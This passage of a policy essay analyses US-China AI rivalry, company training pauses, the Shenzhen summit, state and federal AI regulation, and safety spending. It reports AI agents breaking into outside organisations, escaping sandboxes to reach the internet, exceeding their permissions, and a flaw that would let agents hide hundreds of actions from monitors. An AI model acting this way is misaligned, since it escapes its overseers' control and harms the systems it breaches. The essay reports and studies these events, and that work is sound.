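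Four episodes can prove very little, and even an indicator that perfectly matched the two apparent stalls would have been weak evidence. If an indicator eases in two of the four episodes for reasons unrelated to AI, it has a one-in-six chance of easing in exactly the two apparent stalls, because there are six ways to pick two episodes out of four. With three such indicators, independent of each other, the chance that at least one would match is about 42%.

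The stalls were also short. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so a few disappointing months are unlikely to change their budgets. Three or four years without much progress could, especially if investors lost patience, but nothing like that has happened since 2024.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies chose to slow some of their own work. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, the company announced that it had since paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, affecting the latest models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier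 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

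During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them move between systems, reach the internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It also blocked internet access for its research environments.

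In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving it was more costly than an 11-day pause, because a cancelled release means lost sales. Both companies were soon competing again, however, and released new flagship models in November.

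These pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop when it can't contain its own systems. They are much weaker evidence about whether rivals would respond to restraint with restraint. Eleven days is about 9% of a four-month lead, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises by 0.4 points in that time. A Chinese company could hardly have changed its plans before training resumed. OpenAI also stopped to repair something and then resumed, without offering to slow down permanently.

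OpenAI's delay in announcing the restart also illustrates a problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe in their model of pacing. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. A rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have believed the pause was still in force for three weeks after it ended, which is twice as long as the pause itself. If two countries agreed to pause together, a delay like this would give each plenty of time to get ahead in secret.

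Evaluators inside the company could shorten the delay, but they would need to check more than whether training was running. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

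### American replies to pacing

Pacing got its name in 2026 from an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and from Amodei's September essay. Other company heads responded quickly to the essay. Sam Altman agreed with it and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators permanent access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

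The agreement between Altman and Amodei is limited, because giving evaluators access doesn't slow anyone down. A common limit on speed would be harder to promise, and each company would still need to know that the others were keeping to it. But it matters that competitors could publicly agree even to this much. Two years earlier, companies' warnings about China were mostly arguments for building faster.

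Alexandr Wang is a good example of the change. In January 2025 he bought a newspaper ad telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and had published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, about the danger of losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

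Leading Republicans rejected the idea. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing safety rules into law would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy," wrote that only China was happy about it, and ended with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* gathered these replies shortly before Xi's September visit.

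Trump's slogan is zero-sum because it leaves out the possibility that both countries lose. Cruz acknowledges in his joke that the robots might kill people, but he treats that danger as fixed and asks only who should own the robots. Amodei thinks slower development could reduce the danger. Anyone who disagrees with him would have to explain why slowing down couldn't make AI safer, or why the extra safety isn't worth the risk of a Chinese lead.

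Trump later sounded more cautious. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had some "bad elements" and that people had to watch it. He still opposed international regulation and anything that would "stifle" the technology. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the US government thinks AI is risky, but that its leaders put competition first when they think about China and AI.

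### Why Beijing objected

When Amodei said he wanted to keep democracies as far ahead as possible, China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Leia Wang, the Chinese government sees calls for slower development as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. The newspaper Global Times had read Amodei's essay the same way.

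To Beijing, a plan in which the leader slows down while denying chips to the follower looks like containment, whatever its author intends. So we can't infer from the Foreign Ministry's answer how China would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally. China might reject that too, because it would preserve the American lead, but this is a guess, since nobody in the US government has offered it.

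Xi warned in June 2026 about a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. Yi Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day. Both already see the technology as risky, but to slow down they would need some assurance that doing so wouldn't leave China permanently behind.

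Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, doubts that a "coordinated slowdown" is the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She would start with smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity, stopping terrorists from misusing AI, and having lower-level officials exchange technical information. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

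Sheehan's idea doesn't require either country to trust the other to show restraint. It works for precautions that benefit the country that takes them, such as better protection for its own power grid. It works less well for precautions that slow development, because a country that delays a model by six months bears the whole setback, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a global disaster. An agreement would be most useful for precautions of this kind.

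### The September summit

The two governments still talked about AI. Under Biden, officials held talks devoted to it in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed it in September 2026 at a round of trade negotiations in the United States, and that China's Commerce Ministry described this discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Xi then met Trump in Washington.

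Each government published its own account of the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026".

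The two governments also used different names for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. China kept calling it an AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, a polite reply that neither accepted nor rejected the term. The difference is harmless as long as both sides know what the talks cover. It could cause trouble if negotiators try to limit superintelligence in the usual sense, since the American term now also covers ordinary chatbots.

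The AI agreement was part of a larger package that included tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of the trade truce that was about to expire. The leaders had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Either government might have accepted the AI talks as a friendly gesture that required little and helped the trade talks. So the summit is poor evidence that fear of AI, by itself, brought the two countries together.

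The incident channel would still be useful if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, because Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was unintentional. The example isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government data portal.

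For the channel to work, officials would have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious cases, and would then have to agree on which cases to report to each other. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites would be a likely trigger for a report. Kyle Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

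A low threshold would produce many reports, each revealing something about a company's security and unreleased models. Raising it would protect those secrets but leave officials on both sides with little practice when a real crisis came. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before then.

### What November produced

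On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington issued its new chip rule. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

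When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi said they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Chinese account of the meeting left out the chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents, but that it remained unclear what the system would cover and how it would work. They had already announced in September that they would establish a channel, so two months of diplomacy seem to have added little.

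The main new result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should begin without a person involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

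This covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. A commander who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worries about this. China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies, and he expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

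The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which both governments could count as the promised November round of the dialogue. But neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the press accounts of the Chinese statement mention a separate session, or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

The warm tone of the meeting had other causes too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Xi was courting Trump as the best hope of preventing further export controls. China also had to decide that month whether to keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended, and the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese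 models.

Chan thinks the American lead made the talks easier, because Trump's confidence in it gave him more freedom to approve them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the gap makes cooperation harder, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Both may be right, since a leader can feel secure enough to talk even when a follower that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

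That only partly supports people who want the United States to secure a lead first. They expect a comfortable leader to use its advantage to be careful. Trump used the American advantage to agree to a hotline, but in September he was still reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve it.

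## How race arguments affect safety rules and spending

Trump's reluctance to add safeguards while the United States is ahead suggests that race thinking can affect decisions about safety. It is hard to tell how often it does, because American politicians and companies cite China to support many different policies. A speech shows only that the speaker found the argument useful. A government order or company safety policy that includes the argument is better evidence, though the officials or company might have made the same decision for other reasons.

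### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but thinks dropping the rules would make a country more secure only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and arriving first brought more security than hasty development destroyed.

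The game from the first section shows how much these assumptions matter. Winning adds 10 to a side's payoff, losing subtracts 10, and a disaster subtracts 90 from both sides' payoffs. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and whichever system comes first has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A safety rule that binds only American companies makes their systems less dangerous but may make the United States less likely to win. The table shows how much the rule must reduce the risk from American systems to be worth having.

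| US chance of winning under the rule | Smallest worthwhile cut in the 5% risk |
|---|---|
| **80% (the rule causes no delay)** | Any cut |
| **75%** | About 1.3 percentage points |
| **70%** | About 2.7 percentage points |

If leads don't last, winning might be worth only 2 and losing only −2. A rule that lowered the chance of winning to 75% would then need to cut the risk by only about 0.3 points.

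Abiri argues that leads don't last, mainly by pointing to how quickly China has caught up. He cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's advantage on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. Both comparisons probably exaggerate how much the gap narrowed. Arena is a poor guide to the frontier, and scores on an older test bunch together as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's data suggest that the American lead is short but that companies keep renewing it.

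Ted Cruz assumes an equally short US lead but reaches the opposite conclusion from Abiri. In a September 2026 interview reported in El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, he put the lead at about six months. If Washington shut down the American AI industry, he said, China would catch up in six months and then move far ahead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. Abiri thinks advantages in AI spread quickly whoever has them, while Cruz assumes that a Chinese lead would last. Cruz was also describing a complete shutdown, whereas a testing rule that delayed each model by two weeks would use up about 8% of a six-month lead, if companies could make up the time before the next model.

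Most of Abiri's evidence that rules burden companies little comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation times by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but AI developers would compare it with no regulation. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Scott Alexander offers a rougher estimate specific to AI, that testing and audits would add about 2% to the cost of training.

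Abiri argues that countries without safeguards would first face more cyberattacks, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody controls. Because the technology spreads, a country that rushes would also give its rivals the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but it looks stronger since AI agents broke into real companies in 2026.

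### From a Senate hearing to an executive order

In May 2025, Ted Cruz held a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri notes that the sentiment was bipartisan. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said at the hearing that she wanted to win against China too. Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

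Two weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Almost no senator would have called losing to China acceptable, so the vote shows that the race argument can fail even among people who think the United States must not lose.

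In his AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), Trump then used his own powers, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding and to limit the funding if the rules might make it less effective. He also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, to check whether they unduly burdened AI innovation.

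In December 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

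The race has a documented influence here in the sense that it is an official reason for the policy. But Trump gave other reasons in the same order that don't depend on China. He complained that 50 sets of rules were hard for start-ups to follow, that some states were forcing ideological bias into models, and that state laws interfered with interstate trade. He also told his advisers to leave child safety laws alone when they drafted a national framework, so even in his view the race did not justify removing every rule.

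### What happened to the state laws

The order's effect is clearest in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law Trump had criticized by name. The Justice Department and xAI both sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

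In Colorado, Trump's order, which included a race argument, was followed by a lawsuit and then by a weaker law. However, the state had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed the order, because of objections within Colorado. The law was also aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the case provides little evidence about rules for frontier models.

Attempts to override state laws across the whole country have achieved much less.

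| Attempt | Date | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten-year ban in the budget bill** | May 2025 | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| **Executive Order 14365** | December 2025 | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
| **White House framework for legislation** | March 2026 | Congress has not enacted it |
| **FTC statement that federal rules can override state ones** | July 2026 | A proposal |
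| **FRONTIER Act** | July 2026 | A co-author is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The version introduced in July covered only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

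By then she was in a much stronger position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some Republicans also opposed overriding the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

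Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York approved the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto it. By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Race arguments may have weakened some of these laws or stopped other bills, but they did not stop states from regulating AI.

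### September 2026 and the White House accord

Congress passed no frontier safety law, and the China argument was more effective there. In March 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised that America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. He still wanted a national framework, partly to protect children.

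In September, after Amodei's essay and warnings from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned, a group of Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess so that the House could vote on safeguards, CBS News reported. Johnson told CNN that if the government regulated AI development, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

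The companies want rules mainly because one that slows down alone falls behind its American rivals, whereas a law could slow them all together. Johnson's position doesn't address this. He did say he was sure that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, compared the race to driving towards a cliff and called for a pause on frontier development and a verifiable treaty with China. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports his view that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. If this explains only part of China's progress, though, China would slow less than the United States.

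On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company. No court can enforce it. The accord suggests that fear of China made a binding safety measure harder to pass but did not rule out every measure. Fear of China can't be the whole explanation for the lack of a binding measure, because Trump also called the catastrophic risks a hoax and said the government already had enough power over AI companies.

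### China's binding rules

Chinese law does set safety limits on AI, contrary to Cruz's claim in his September interview that the Chinese were setting none. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

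These rules can cause significant delays. Abiri cites a report that Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its security assessment. That is longer than China's recent lag behind the frontier, and it seems to count against Abiri's claim that well-designed rules barely slow development. He adds that most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised.

Cruz would be closer to the truth if he meant that China's rules don't deal with the dangers Amodei describes. The rules mainly cover what chatbots say to the public, and a model could pass a political test and still be able to escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also don't cover systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

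Beijing may have made a regulation sacrifice of its own. Officials dropped a general licensing requirement from the 2023 draft, and an accuracy requirement that developers could not have met. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach could give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri admits that the evidence for Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials don't debate such decisions in public. But the government relaxed rules that slowed companies down while keeping political control of AI output, so it seems to give up only the kinds of safety it values less than speed.

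### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic provides the clearest written evidence of competition changing a safety commitment. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would be less able to do useful safety research.

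Anthropic might never have kept its old promise when tested, but changing it still matters because it alters what outsiders can hold the company to. The change also follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The most important competitors for this clause are American, since Google and OpenAI are closer to Anthropic than any Chinese company is.

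Other developers have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether the rest of the industry did.

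The argument for such clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing the same request prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own system. A rival's carelessness doesn't make the company's own system safer, and a second escaped model adds to the danger from the first.

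The clauses also make mistakes more harmful. A company that wrongly believes its rival has dropped a safeguard may drop its own, which would give the rival grounds to do the same. OpenAI's promise to announce any change reduces this risk. Companies will sometimes pause training even with rivals close behind, as they did in 2026, but those pauses came only after real break-ins.

### What is known about safety spending

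If race thinking reduces safety investment, we would expect companies to devote a smaller share of their staff and budgets to safety as rivalry grows. The public data are too patchy to test this.

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. He found that the field had been growing, which doesn't fit a simple claim that the race crowds out safety work. But AI companies were growing quickly too, so safety's share of all AI work could still have fallen. The estimate also depends on who counts as a safety researcher, since making a model follow instructions more reliably may improve its safety, its sales or both.

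The best-known figure on computing power for safety comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", a complaint about commercial pressure that didn't blame China.

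The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testers described the change to the newspaper, and the report agrees with what Miles Brundage wrote about the industry. Automated tests might explain part of the change, since they let testers do more in a day. None of the figures separates the effects of rivalry with China from those of competition between American companies, so they can't show how much difference calmer relations between the two governments would make.

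Better data would track several kinds of safety investment at the same companies over several years, using the same definitions. Researchers could then check whether that investment changed after a rival released a strong model. If DeepSeek's R1 led American companies to shorten their safety tests, for instance, the change should have shown up in the first half of 2025.

### When rivalry pays for safety

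Governments sometimes support safety work because of rivalry. Trump's Action Plan included a programme to research how AI models arrive at their answers (interpretability), how to control AI systems, and how to make them resist attacks. Its stated reason was that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan also called for better testing of AI models. ARI, an advocacy group, praised these measures but warned that the threat to withhold money from states could deepen party divisions. Customers such as banks and hospitals can also encourage safety work by refusing to buy models that fail too often, and insurers can do so by charging more to cover them.

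Companies have also used the China argument in this way. In its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic cited China's progress as a reason for the government to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly, and used the same race argument to urge the government to remove regulatory barriers to the rapid use of AI.

The argument has also produced new restrictions that an American company opposed. After the controversy over Jensen Huang's alleged links to Chinese intelligence, members of both parties pushed to add tougher chip export rules to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson supported the idea. Johnson, who said that regulating AI developers would help China, was willing to regulate America's largest chip-maker out of the same concern.

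Rivalry mainly leads governments to fund safety work that gives their own side an advantage, such as protecting against spies or making sure weapons work as intended. It gives them less reason to fund research on dangers that would hurt both sides equally. Some research serves both purposes. For example, a method for detecting hidden goals in a model would be useful to the military and to everyone else.

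Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more pessimistic about military AI. They argue that AI developers use talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk than engineers would tolerate in other dangerous systems. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be. During the Cold War, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West don't measure how much risk today's armed forces accept, so their claim that standards have fallen is hard to check. But Starr's work shows that a country can set strict limits on a dangerous technology during an arms race.

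### Whether companies would object anyway

Companies might oppose the same rules even if China had no AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for a 2018 Senate hearing saying that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, but Facebook would almost certainly have opposed a break-up anyway. When CCIA asked for a veto in Connecticut, it complained about a "fragmented regulatory environment", a common business objection that doesn't depend on foreign competition.

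CCIA's case for a single national law is also mostly about money. Using the group's own assumptions, its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. Google made a similar request in its submission on the Action Plan, but justified it partly on national security grounds.

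If companies would have lobbied the same way without the China argument, the argument matters only when it persuades lawmakers who would otherwise have voted for a rule. Johnson and Cruz may be examples, but both also generally prefer light regulation. The failure of the ten-year ban is easier to interpret because senators heard the argument and rejected the ban anyway.

### What Americans think

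Shortly after Xi's September visit, Johnson also dismissed resistance to new data centres as a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation), as Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* reports. The social network X had identified about 200,000 accounts suspected of belonging to a Chinese bot farm, but only about 200 of them had posted material that could influence the debate about AI and energy. So few accounts are unlikely to explain why 65% of Americans in a University of Massachusetts poll opposed a data centre in their own community.

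Opinion on safety is similar. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent a catastrophe, and 55% supported slowing AI development. Far more people prioritized safe development than global competitiveness. Answers like these depend on how the question is worded, and people who choose safety in a poll might change their minds after a month of advertisements about China.

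To test whether race talk changes minds, researchers could show one randomly chosen group of respondents a message about the race with China, show a second group no message, and ask both about the same safety rule. A third group could read about the danger AI poses to both countries, to test whether this makes people more willing to cooperate. The September poll made no such comparison, so we can't use it to measure the effect of race talk. But Americans had already been hearing about the race for years, and most still wanted slower AI progress.
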